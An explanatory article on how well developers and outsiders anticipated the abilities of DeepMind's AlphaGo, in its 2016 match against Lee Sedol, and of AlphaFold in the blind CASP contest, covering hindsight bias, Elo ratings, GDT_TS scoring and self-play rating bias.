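# AlphaGo and AlphaFold: what DeepMind expected of its systems and what they did

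## What it means for a developer to anticipate a system's abilities

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory that Google owns, built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professional Go players of his generation. In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold predicted most of the structures in a blind contest called CASP about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. People inside and outside DeepMind had expectations before both events, and someone other than DeepMind scored the results, so anyone can compare what people expected with what the programs did.

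The comparison matters because preparation takes time. Suppose a laboratory plans to train a program that may be good at breaking into computer networks. If its staff can forecast that ability some months ahead, they can restrict access, warn network defenders, or decide not to train it. Otherwise, they find out when they test the finished program, or later from its users.

Developers of large generative models, such as the language model GPT-3, train them to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data. They can predict the loss well from regularities known as scaling laws, but they are much less able to predict which specific abilities a model will have. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) concludes that this makes the consequences of releasing a model difficult to anticipate. Narrow systems can have the same problem. A Go program's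 overall strength is an average over many opponents and positions, and a protein predictor's typical accuracy is an average over many proteins. A developer could forecast either average correctly without knowing that the program always fails on one kind of position or protein.

### Upward and downward surprise

An upward surprise happens when a system does more than certain people expected, and a downward surprise when it does less, or fails where they expected it to succeed. Someone who expected an ability in ten years and sees it in two has also had an upward surprise, even if they never doubted that it would come.

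Both definitions need to name a group of people, because a result can surprise outsiders without surprising the developers. Developers see internal tests, while outsiders often see only what the developers publish. If a result surprises the public but the developers had measured it weeks earlier, the surprise is evidence of secrecy and only weak evidence about whether the result was predictable. The developers' surprise matters most for the safety argument, since they are the ones who can act before release. Outsiders matter more for failures, because they use the finished system in ways its makers never thought to try.

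An ability that developers didn't mention beforehand is hard to classify. If they never considered the task, they had no expectation for the system to exceed. It still seems fair to call the result an upward surprise for them, but the evidence for this is weaker than when a forecast turns out wrong, because they may have had an expectation they didn't write down.

### What counts as evidence of an expectation

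A dated public forecast is the best evidence of what someone expected, because its wording is fixed and anyone can hold the forecaster to it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who works on protein structure, published one after the 2018 round of CASP. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* he wrote that if the trend continued, the problem might count as solved, in terms of a protein's gross shape, "in two CASPs, i.e. four years", with a mean score of about 85 out of 100. The date and score made the forecast specific enough to be proved wrong, though he also warned that nobody had a real reason to believe the trend would continue. Public forecasts can be distorted because they have an audience. A company may promise too much to attract money, or too little so that success looks better.

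Internal measurements rank next, below public forecasts. A team might rate its program by playing it against earlier versions of itself, or score it on proteins kept out of the training data. Such results often show better than any statement what the developers had reason to expect. They rank lower because outsiders usually see them only if the developer chooses to publish them, generally after the event, and unfavorable results may never be published. They also require inference, since a program's record against its own earlier versions is not enough by itself to predict how it will do against a human champion.

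A remark made in an interview or at a press conference before the result can be dated, but it seldom includes a probability. A developer who says they are "confident" might mean 60% or 95%, and may be choosing their words because their opponent is present.

Recollections after the result are the weakest evidence of what a developer expected, because even honest people tend to exaggerate how well they foresaw an outcome once they know it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives an example in which researchers ask how many muscles a person uses for talking, and someone guesses 30. The researchers then reveal that the answer is 72 and ask the person to recall the original guess. Recalled guesses tend to drift towards the right answer, even when researchers tell people to ignore it. The effect also occurs outside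 the laboratory. *Postdiction* recounts that people later overestimated how well they had predicted the restoration of relations between the United States and China around President Nixon's visit.

*Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* sets out psychologists' two main explanations for why people misremember their predictions once they know the outcome. Learning the outcome may damage the old memory or make it harder to retrieve. Or people may reconstruct a judgment they no longer remember by starting from the outcome and adjusting too little. The paper also rates the evidence for motives such as self-flattery as generally weak, so a developer with nothing to gain can still misremember.

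Hindsight bias has limits. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) had people judge the probability of an outcome several times. Knowing the outcome raised their estimates, but the estimates fell when the researchers then asked them to judge as if the event had not yet happened, which suggests that people can partly set an outcome aside. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants who learned what had happened rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before, yet their memory of their own expectations moved towards the outcome. Someone can therefore sincerely say in an interview that nobody saw a result coming and still misreport what they themselves had expected.

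AlQuraishi wrote about his expectations both before and after the 2020 round, so his later account can be partly checked. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* sets his published forecast beside a second expectation, which he admitted he "never wrote", that most proteins would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. Readers must take the second on trust. He remembered the published forecast as a median between 70 and 90 for 2022, whereas the 2018 text gives a mean of about 85. The error is small, and it did not move his forecast towards the actual result, a median of 92.4 in 2020, so hindsight bias is not the obvious cause. But it shows that a careful expert can remember his own forecast less precisely after two years. However, when people on Twitter credited him with having predicted the result, he told them flatly that he had not, and a recollection deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's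 interest.

### Go and the Elo scale

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. If neither of two neighbouring enemy groups can make two eyes, each side races to fill the other's liberties first, and players can often predict the winner by counting liberties. Play stops when both players pass. The player who has surrounded more territory wins, after White receives extra points for moving second, which usually include a half point to prevent draws.

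Brute calculation, which served computer chess well, fails in Go. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) estimates that Go has around 10^170 possible positions, against around 10^47 in chess and about 10^80 atoms in the visible universe. Black has 361 possible first moves in Go, while White has 20 in chess. Even a program that looked many moves ahead would still have to judge who was winning in the positions it reached, and this is the harder part. A chess program can make a rough judgment by adding up the value of the pieces. In Go, all stones are worth the same, and whether a large group lives or dies may depend on a fight that is still dozens of moves away. DeepMind used neural networks to judge positions and to pick out the few moves worth examining.

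To express how strong a player is, Go programmers borrowed a scale from chess. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised it so that the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score E, which in a game without draws is the chance of winning, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

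Players with equal ratings each win half their games. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player wins 76% of games. A gap of 400 gives 1/1.1, or 91%. For a gap of d points, the stronger player's odds of winning are 10^(d/400) to 1, so every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and a gap of 800 gives 100 to 1, or 99%.

Raters use the formula in reverse to estimate a rating gap from results. A player who wins 76% of many games against another is about 200 points stronger. If a player wins every game, the implied gap is infinite, so the estimate is unusable. A short match is also weak evidence of the gap. If games are independent, a player who is 400 points stronger wins all five games of a five-game match only about 62% of the time, and a player who is 200 points stronger does so about 25% of the time.

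The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength. If Anna is rated 200 points above Ben, and Ben 200 above Carla, the formula predicts that Anna will score 91% against Carla, even if they have never played each other. No single rating can accurately describe a player who beats the champion and loses to beginners. The assumption matters most for ratings from self-play, in which a program plays only against itself or its earlier versions, because using such a rating to forecast a match against a human relies entirely on that assumption.

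### Protein structure and GDT_TS

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and each link in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a particular shape, and the protein's work in the cell largely depends on that shape. Predicting a protein's structure means working out the position of each residue in space from the order of the residues. CASP scores a prediction by comparing the predicted position of one carbon atom in each residue, the alpha carbon, with its position in the structure that experimenters found.

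The main score is GDT_TS (Global Distance Test Total Score). *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* (Li, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2016) traces its use in CASP's assessments back to 1998. According to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, a computer lays the predicted structure over the real one and finds the percentage of alpha carbons that lie within 1 ångström of their true positions, then within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring alpha carbons in a chain are a little under 4 ångströms apart.

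If a prediction for a protein of 100 residues puts 45 of them within 1 ångström of their true positions, 70 within 2, 90 within 4 and 99 within 8, its GDT_TS is (45 + 70 + 90 + 99) / 4, or 76. The older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares the errors before averaging them, so one misplaced loose end of the chain can give an otherwise good prediction a bad score. In GDT_TS, the loose end counts only as a few residues outside the cutoffs.

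In his post on the 2020 round, AlQuraishi explains roughly what the scores mean. A random prediction scores about 20. At about 50, the predicted chain takes broadly the right path through space, and at about 70 it follows that path accurately. Above 90, the small details are also right, including the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone.

The score at which a prediction becomes as good as an experiment is less settled. Bouatta and colleagues put it above 95, while the organisers of CASP put it near 90. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for the lower figure. Experiments contain errors, so even a perfect method is very unlikely to score 100, and the trend lines of earlier rounds pointed to a limit of about 90 for the easiest proteins. A score of 90 corresponds to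 a root-mean-square deviation of about 1.5 ångströms. Near the top of the scale, a difference of two or three points between predictions may therefore reflect experimental error as much as differences between the programs. Li and colleagues similarly complain that without estimates of uncertainty it is hard to tell which differences between close predictions are significant.

### How CASP keeps its test blind

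CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures are about to be solved, or are solved but unpublished, and send out only the sequences. In 2020, research groups had three weeks to return predictions and automatic servers had 72 hours. Independent assessors then compared the predictions with the experimental structures.

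Predictors do not know the structures and, according to *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*, assessors do not know whose prediction they are judging. In the rules for its seventeenth round, CASP (2026) also bars assessors from competing in the parts of the contest they judge and tells participants not to contact assessors directly. Under CASP's *Target Submission Instructions*, a laboratory that offers a protein must withhold its structure for at least four weeks. Until predictions close, it may not release the structure in any form, including preprints, conference abstracts and pictures on a web page. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive where biologists deposit structures, withholds deposits that laboratories mark as CASP targets, currently for eight weeks.

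These precautions matter especially for a program like AlphaFold, which learns from the structures in that archive. If a test protein's structure were already there, a high score might mean only that the program had been trained on the answer or something close to it. The developers also cannot check a prediction against an unpublished structure in advance, so any claim they make about their chances before the assessment is a real forecast.

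CASP's rounds are all blind, but they are not equally hard. In his 2018 post, AlQuraishi cautioned that mean scores are hard to compare because the difficulty of the proteins varies. He also reports that the organisers measured the 2020 set and found it harder than those of the previous few rounds. CASP now deliberately favours difficult proteins. In its 2026 call for proteins, it tells laboratories that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3, a later version of the program, already does well on it. A developer who forecasts a CASP score two years ahead is therefore also guessing how hard the proteins will be, before anyone has chosen them.

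## October 2015 to March 2016: what DeepMind and others expected before the Lee Sedol match

In October 2015 Zen, one of the two strongest commercial Go programs, lost a best-of-five challenge 3–1 to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German amateur champion. Programs had beaten strong professionals on the full-sized board, but only with a handicap of three or more stones, which the weaker side places before play begins. The British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016) gives this history as background to a match DeepMind held in secret that same month, in which AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the reigning European champion, 5–0 without a handicap.

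Specialists had expected such a result much later. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the rival program Crazy Stone, guessed that it would take "maybe ten years", which Google DeepMind (2016) later quoted in its press material. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that since programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind published the Fan Hui result on 27 January 2016 and announced that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in March. Outsiders then had six weeks to form their expectations from ten games and one scientific paper.

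### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves to choose from, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can follow every line of play to the end. AlphaGo's policy network narrowed down the moves to consider, and its value network judged positions without playing the game out (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

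The team first trained the policy network to imitate people, by having it predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet Go server. The best version was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, against 44.4% for the best network from any other group. AlphaGo used a slightly less accurate version. When each network played the moves it preferred, without search, the most accurate version won 69% of its games against the one AlphaGo used. Inside the full program, the most accurate version won only 5% of its games, because it needed about 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, so the search could examine far fewer positions.

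Next the team copied the policy network and improved the copy by having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. After a day and 1.28 million games, the copy beat the original more than 80% of the time. Without looking ahead, the copy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which simulated 100,000 games before each move.

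The value network estimated the result of a game from a board position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Silver and colleagues first tried training it on the human games, but it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could learn to recognise the game instead of judging the position. They then had the improved policy network play 30 million new games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. Its error on new positions was then almost the same as its error on the positions it had trained on.

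AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search. Each simulation had four steps:

1. The program starts from the current position and follows the branches of the tree, choosing at each position the move with the highest score, for whichever side is to play.
2. When it comes to a position at the edge of the tree that it has reached often enough, it adds that position to the tree. The policy network gives each legal move there a prior probability, P.
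3. It evaluates the position at the edge in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, and a much cruder and faster policy plays the game out to the end to see who wins. AlphaGo gave the two results equal weight.
4. It passes the combined result back along the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average result, Q, changes accordingly.

The score in the first step is

score = Q + 5 × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + visits to this move)

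Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus, which is larger for moves that the policy network rates as likely and that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 99 visits and an average result of 0.10, so its bonus is 0.25 and its score 0.35. Move B has a prior of only 0.02, one visit and an average result of −0.05. Its bonus is 0.5 and its score 0.45, so the search tries B next. If B keeps turning out well, its average rises and the search visits it more often. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. It could therefore play a move that its policy network, trained on human games, had rated unlikely.

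The same formula can make the search overlook a good move. If move C has a prior of one in ten thousand and no visits, its bonus is 0.005, and the search will not try it until the other moves look bad. This does little harm if C is one of AlphaGo's own options, since AlphaGo only misses an opportunity. But the program uses the same procedure to predict its opponent's moves. If the opponent finds a strong reply that the policy network rated very unlikely, AlphaGo may have barely searched it.

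Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with the network trained to imitate people than with the stronger network produced by self-play. They presumed this was because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while self-play teaches a network to concentrate on the single best one. But the value network, which judges positions, did better when trained on the stronger network's games. Those games show only who wins when that network plays both sides. If it misplays some kind of position as both Black and White, the value network will learn to misjudge such positions, and more such games will not correct the error.

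### The Fan Hui match

Before the match, DeepMind tested AlphaGo against other Go programs, and the single-machine version won 494 of 495 games. Even when it gave the strongest programs four handicap stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. A version running on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. These results showed that AlphaGo was the strongest program, but not how it compared with professionals, because no other program had reached professional level.

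DeepMind needed a human opponent, so it invited Fan Hui to London. He and AlphaGo played ten games from 5 to 9 October 2015, two a day. In the five formal games, each side had an hour, then three 30-second periods. The five informal games had only the 30-second periods. Fan chose the conditions, and both sides agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2. It won the first formal game narrowly on points, and Fan resigned the other four.

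Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the match after signing a non-disclosure agreement. He had played AlphaGo beforehand and lost by about 17 points. He wrote in the British Go Journal that it was clearly as strong as a good amateur, but it seemed to make a couple of elementary errors and he was not convinced that it was as strong as a professional. In the third game AlphaGo gave away a very large corner without gaining enough in return, and Manning called one of its moves "particularly crass". Fan then made a catastrophic mistake and lost. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who studied the games, thought AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan but doubted that it was strong enough for the world's top players.

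Silver and colleagues used Fan's known rating to place the programs on the human rating scale. They set him at 2,908, added all ten games to the tournament results, and put the distributed version of AlphaGo at 3,140, or 232 points above him. That is close to what the Elo formula gives from the ten games alone. AlphaGo won eight of them, and a player who wins 80% of games is about 240 points stronger. But ten games are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for eight wins in ten runs from about 44% to 97%, so AlphaGo might have been slightly weaker than Fan or more than 600 points stronger. The five formal games alone don't give a better estimate, because a 5–0 score doesn't correspond to any finite rating gap.

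DeepMind had no other results against a professional to narrow this range. Chris Maddison, a doctoral student at Toronto who worked on AlphaGo, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that a program's wins against other programs measure its strength, but it is hard to know whether those measurements are accurate until it plays a human. The team used the games against Fan as its reference point, and they showed how strong AlphaGo had been in October. "Going in to this match, we didn't know its ability now", he said, at least against a player as strong as Lee. Maddison was speaking after AlphaGo had won, when hindsight bias would tend to make people remember being more confident, so his admission is fairly good evidence.

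### What DeepMind measured over the winter

Between October and March, the team improved the policy network, the value network and the search, and moved the program from graphics processors to chips that Google had designed for neural networks. The best internal evidence of the improvement was a handicap test in which the March version gave the October version three to four stones and still won more than half of the games. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, four handicap stones raised Crazy Stone's Elo rating from 1,929 to 2,526, Zen's from 1,888 to 2,413 and Pachi's from 1,298 to 1,756. Four stones were therefore worth about 460 to 600 points, and apparently more for stronger players, who make better use of them. This suggests that AlphaGo had gained roughly 500 points in five months, and possibly a good deal more.

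DeepMind's rating for the March version implies a much larger gain. On the team's chart it was near 4,500, about 1,350 points above the published rating of the version that played Fan. Taken literally, a rating of 4,500 means that Fan would win about one game in ten thousand against it, but DeepMind cautioned on the chart that the ratings came from self-play.

The caution was needed because a program that plays only other versions of itself can get better at beating them without improving as much at Go. A new version may learn to exploit a habit of the previous one that no human has. If both versions misjudge the same kind of position, neither will take advantage of the other's mistake, so it won't lower the rating. Small overestimates can also add up when raters measure each of many versions against the one before. The handicap test had some of the same defects because the opponent was again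 AlphaGo, but it didn't rely on a chain of intermediate versions.

DeepMind presented these figures after the match, so the outsiders who made forecasts in February did not have them. Those forecasters had the October games and Hassabis's statement that the program had improved.

### What DeepMind said about its chances

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, sounded confident in public. At a scientific meeting in Washington in mid-February, he said that most Go players gave AlphaGo "a less than 5 percent chance of winning", and "what they don't realize is how much our system has improved", GeekWire reported. He gave no percentage himself, so the remark shows only that he thought the players' estimate was too low.

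Other DeepMind statements from these weeks left the result open. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, told a mailing list for Go programmers in January that the match would show "whether we finally have a Go program that is stronger than any human". In the press release of 22 February, Hassabis spoke of the good the match would do "whether we win or lose". The only figure for DeepMind's expectation appears in the organisers' list of questions that journalists might ask. One draft question, for the Korea Baduk Association, the body for professional Go in South Korea, presupposes that DeepMind expected a 50:50 chance. Somebody preparing the press event believed that, or thought reporters would. The question is not a statement by DeepMind, and nobody there seems to have publicly given odds for the match.

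On 8 March, the day before the first game, Hassabis was more guarded. The Korea JoongAng Daily's report of the press conference, *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*, quotes him as saying that the team needed to see "if there is any weakness we don't know about". He added that there might be something the program didn't do, and that playing "a genius like Lee" would show how it coped. He also said AlphaGo would not learn during the match, because it needed thousands of games to improve.

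Taken together, the confident remarks, the modest ones and the winter's tests suggest that the developers expected to win but had real doubts. The tests showed a large improvement, which gave the team confidence, as Maddison said. But the developers did not know how far the improvement would carry over to a human opponent, and Hassabis allowed that the program might have weaknesses they had not found.

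### What outsiders forecast

Professional players studied the October games and concluded that Lee would win. Maddison's interviewer at the University of Toronto reports that they gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance in each game. Forecasters should not have treated the games as independent, because nobody knew how much AlphaGo had improved, and a program strong enough to win one game would probably win others. A professional who thought there was a 5% chance that AlphaGo had overtaken Lee should have given it about a 5% chance of winning the match. If the games had been independent, the professionals' estimates would have implied less than a 1% chance of AlphaGo winning at least three of five.

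The professionals whom Google DeepMind quoted in its press release were less dismissive than that figure suggests:

- Ke Jie, a top Chinese player, had thought that a computer would not beat a human within ten years. He now found the October result "unbelievable", and still expected Lee to win.
- Lee Changho, a Korean player of the highest professional rank, also picked Lee, though he reasoned that DeepMind would not have issued the challenge unless it thought it had a chance.
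- Kang Dongyoon noticed that AlphaGo made huge mistakes in standard sequences that he could not understand a computer making. He expected it to win some games and lose the match. He disagreed with people who said that Lee was getting a million dollars for nothing, and said that he would have been afraid in Lee's place.
- Yoo Changhyuk, who coached the Korean national team, gave the most careful answer. Lee would win easily if AlphaGo was still at its October level, but nobody outside DeepMind knew how far it had come since.

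Lee had the same difficulty. He thought AlphaGo had been slightly weaker than him in October and had not had time to catch up, though the result would be hard to guess in a year or two. In the press release he said he was confident he could win, "at least this time", and by then he was predicting a score of 5–0. At the press conference on 8 March, after hearing DeepMind explain the algorithm, he said that it "may have acquired human intuition to some extent" and that he should be a little more nervous. He now thought the score would probably not be 5–0, but he still expected to win.

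Go programmers, who were closer to the technology, came to a similar view. In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, Anders Kierulf listed ways DeepMind could improve the program in five months: more training positions for the value network, a better balance between it and the fast playouts, and more computing power. He expected the March version to be significantly stronger. But he noted that AlphaGo had made a mistake in its second game against Fan because it misread the whole board, and that adding that one position to the 30 million it had trained on would not correct it. He predicted that Lee would "lose a game or two but win the match".

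Forecasters who were not Go specialists disagreed more. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) let anyone enter a probability, and the site combined them. One participant, whose record had earned him the site's title of superforecaster, began at 10% and later went down to 5%. He argued that Fan would be very lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, but had won two of ten against AlphaGo. He also noted that chess programs had needed nine years to get from beating an international master to beating the world champion, and cited a Korean professional, Myungwan Kim, who had argued that a program that played mostly against itself would stop improving. Another superforecaster gave AlphaGo an 8% chance.

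His comparison with Fan can be turned into numbers, but the result depends heavily on how often Fan would beat Lee. If Fan would win one game in ten, Lee was about 380 points stronger than Fan. AlphaGo in October was about 240 points stronger than Fan. The remaining gap of 140 gives the October version a 31% chance in each game and a 17% chance of winning the match. If Fan would win only one game in twenty, AlphaGo's chance of winning the match falls to about 4%. So 5% was a reasonable forecast for the October program from someone who rated Fan's chances that low. With the 500 points that DeepMind's handicap test suggests AlphaGo gained over the winter, it wins roughly 80 to 90% of games, and the match more than nine times in ten. The calculation assumes that ratings carry over from one opponent to another, which nobody had tested. Even so, most of the difference between the superforecaster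 and DeepMind came from the winter's improvement, which only DeepMind had measured.

Another participant in the discussion tried to infer that number from DeepMind's behaviour. DeepMind had chosen the date itself, and he asked why it hadn't picked April or May to get more time if it thought its chances were 5%. He also asked why it would offer a million dollars in prize money. The superforecaster replied that he didn't want to read too much into the team's actions. The argument from the date was stronger, because a company that expected to lose in March had little reason to hurry, whereas a million dollars was a small price for Google to pay for worldwide publicity, even for a match it lost.

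The crowd as a whole gave more weight to this kind of evidence than the professionals did. GeekWire reported in mid-February that forecasters on Good Judgment Open put AlphaGo's chances a little above 50%, while the odds on BitBet, a Bitcoin betting site, had shifted back and forth and then favoured Lee. On 8 March, before the first game, forecasters gave AlphaGo a 65% chance on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, a similar site.

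Good Judgment Open's page now shows a final forecast of 98%. The question stayed open until 12 March, after two of the five games, so that figure includes what forecasters had learned by watching AlphaGo play and is not a pre-match forecast.

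## March 2016 and after: the five games, AlphaGo's successors and the argument over trends

AlphaGo secured the match against Lee Sedol by winning the first three games, on 9, 10 and 12 March 2016. Lee won the fourth game on 13 March and AlphaGo won the fifth on 15 March, for a final score of 4–1.

AlphaGo did better than the professionals had expected. It is less clear whether it also exceeded the developers' expectations. Maddison told the University of Toronto that the mood after the first game was shock and that "no one expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did", though the team was confident from its own tests. The developers could not foresee individual moves, including the two that became the best known of the match, one by each player.

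### Move 37

In game two AlphaGo, playing Black, played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, in an open part of the board. Players usually prefer the third or fourth line at that stage. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond*, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play the move, according to Hurley in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*.

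That figure is less remarkable than it sounds, because most of the 250 or so legal moves are bad, and a policy network trained on human games must give many of them a probability below one in a thousand. It was unusual, however, for AlphaGo to play one of them.

The formula for AlphaGo's search explains how it could choose a move with a prior of one in ten thousand. The bonus for an untried move grows with the square root of the visits to the position, so with that prior it is only 0.005 after 100 visits but 0.1 after 40,000. If the best alternative has an average result of 0.1 and an untried move starts with an average of zero, the search will try the unlikely move after roughly 40,000 visits. The version that played Lee examined about 100,000 positions a second, so this took less than a second. After that, the results mattered more than the prior. If the move kept turning out better than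 the alternatives, its average rose, the search returned to it, and after a minute or two it could have the most visits. Maddison said that human-like preferences guide the search at first, but AlphaGo can "overwhelm that bias" when it finds moves that lead to better outcomes.

The developers had therefore knowingly built a program that could overrule its human-trained network, but they did not know when it would do so or with which move. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of AlphaGo's creators as saying "we have no idea what moves it will come up with". Move 37 exceeded professional players' expectations and contradicted their ideas about the opening. The developers had not foreseen the move, but it came from an ability they had designed the program to have.

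### Move 78

AlphaGo held a strong position through the first half of game four. Then Lee, playing White, wedged his 78th move between two black stones in the centre. AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 and resigned after move 180, as American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reported. According to Maddison, AlphaGo had given Lee's move a one-in-ten-thousand chance too.

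The low prior did more harm here than at move 37, because Lee's wedge lay further down the tree, where the search makes fewer visits. If the search had visited a position several moves ahead 400 times, and the wedge was a possible reply there, the bonus for trying it would have been 5 × 0.0001 × 20, or 0.01. The search would almost certainly have examined other replies instead. AlphaGo could therefore have played into a position where the wedge was dangerous without ever examining that move.

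This can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for move 79. The low probability that the policy network had given Lee's move no longer mattered once he had played it. AlphaGo searched for a reply to the wedge and still chose badly, so it must also have misjudged the positions that came next. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the mistake was at move 79, when the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo had played three more moves in between based on a false estimate. The team called a position that the program persistently misjudges in this way a "delusion".

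Lee's wedge was a brilliant way to beat AlphaGo, but Black probably had a correct answer to it. On the day of the game, a strong amateur wrote in a forum thread started by apetresc (2016), *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, that two professional commentators, Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee, had not found a way to make the wedge work against correct replies. Four years later, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed the game with KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, which David Wu and volunteers built on DeepMind's published methods. KataGo's evaluation kept Black comfortably ahead.

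Silver cancelled the team's plans for the next day, Hurley reports, and the team looked for a bug but found none. Nine years later Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on AlphaGo, told Hurley that the "bug" was simply Lee's inventive move. If that is right, the code worked as intended, and the fault was in what the networks had learned. No one can find that kind of fault by reading the program. Maddison said in 2016 that it was difficult to tell which of AlphaGo's weaknesses had lost the game.

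Silver gave a similar explanation on the day, in a statement printed by the news site beSUCCESS. He said that because AlphaGo learned from self-play, it was "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur", and hard to find weaknesses "from internal evaluations alone". NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) added a practical reason: the programmers said they weren't good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves. The loss surprised them in that they hadn't known of this particular weakness. But Hassabis had said before the match that AlphaGo might have weaknesses they didn't know about, and they had no way to find them without a match against someone like Lee.

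Lee believed that AlphaGo had more trouble playing Black and responded badly to unexpected moves, DW reported. He asked to play Black in game five to show that he could also win without the advantage he thought White gave him. Early on, AlphaGo let a white group die with a move that looked like another blunder. Fan Hui, who studied AlphaGo's data for his commentary, wrote in *Game 5* that the program "was not confused the way it had been in game 4" and that its estimate of its chances had barely changed. The estimate rose from 56% at move 26 to over 70% at move 68 and 92% at move 144. Human commentators thought the game was close until the very end, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo won after 280 moves.

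AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was a better guide than the commentators in game five, but it was badly wrong for about eight moves in game four. Nothing about the number distinguished the two cases during the games, so the developers couldn't rely on it to tell when AlphaGo was misjudging its position.

### Scoring the forecasts

Three estimates of AlphaGo's strength can be compared with the match result, two of them made before the match began. Professionals had given AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance in each game. DeepMind's self-play chart put the March version near 4,500, about 1,000 points above Lee, whose rating was around 3,500, the figure Miles Brundage used in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* the day before the match. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rated the version that beat Lee at 3,739. That is about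 220 to 240 points above Lee, and this section uses the lower figure.

Under the Elo formula, a 1,000-point gap gives the stronger player a 99.7% chance of winning each game, and a 220-point gap gives a 78% chance. If each game is independent and AlphaGo wins it with probability p, the chance of a 4–1 score is 5 × p⁴ × (1 − p), because the single loss can fall in any of the five games.

| Figure for AlphaGo's strength | Chance per game | Chance of winning the match | Chance of exactly 4–1 |
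|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals (upper end) | 10% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Self-play chart, 1,000 points above Lee | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 1.6% |
| Later rating, 220 points above Lee | 78% | 93% | 41% |

By these numbers, the professionals' estimate was the least accurate. The self-play chart was also wrong, since it implied less than a 2% chance that AlphaGo would lose even one game, but the actual score of 4–1 was about 35 times as likely under it as under the professionals' estimate. With a gap of 220 points, 4–1 is the most likely score, ahead of 5–0 at 29%.

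The last row is not a forecast, though, because Silver and colleagues included the Lee match in the results from which they computed the ratings. They did so because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". A player who wins four games out of five is about 240 points stronger than the opponent, so the match result helps explain AlphaGo's rating. The two players' ratings also come from different scales. Lee's is based on games between humans, while AlphaGo's is based on games between programs and tied to the human scale by only two matches.

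The correction shows how much the self-play chart had overstated AlphaGo's improvement. The October version stayed at about 3,140 on both scales, while the March version fell from about 4,500 to 3,739. This reduced the winter's gain from about 1,350 points to about 600, close to the estimate that DeepMind already had from its handicap test before the match.

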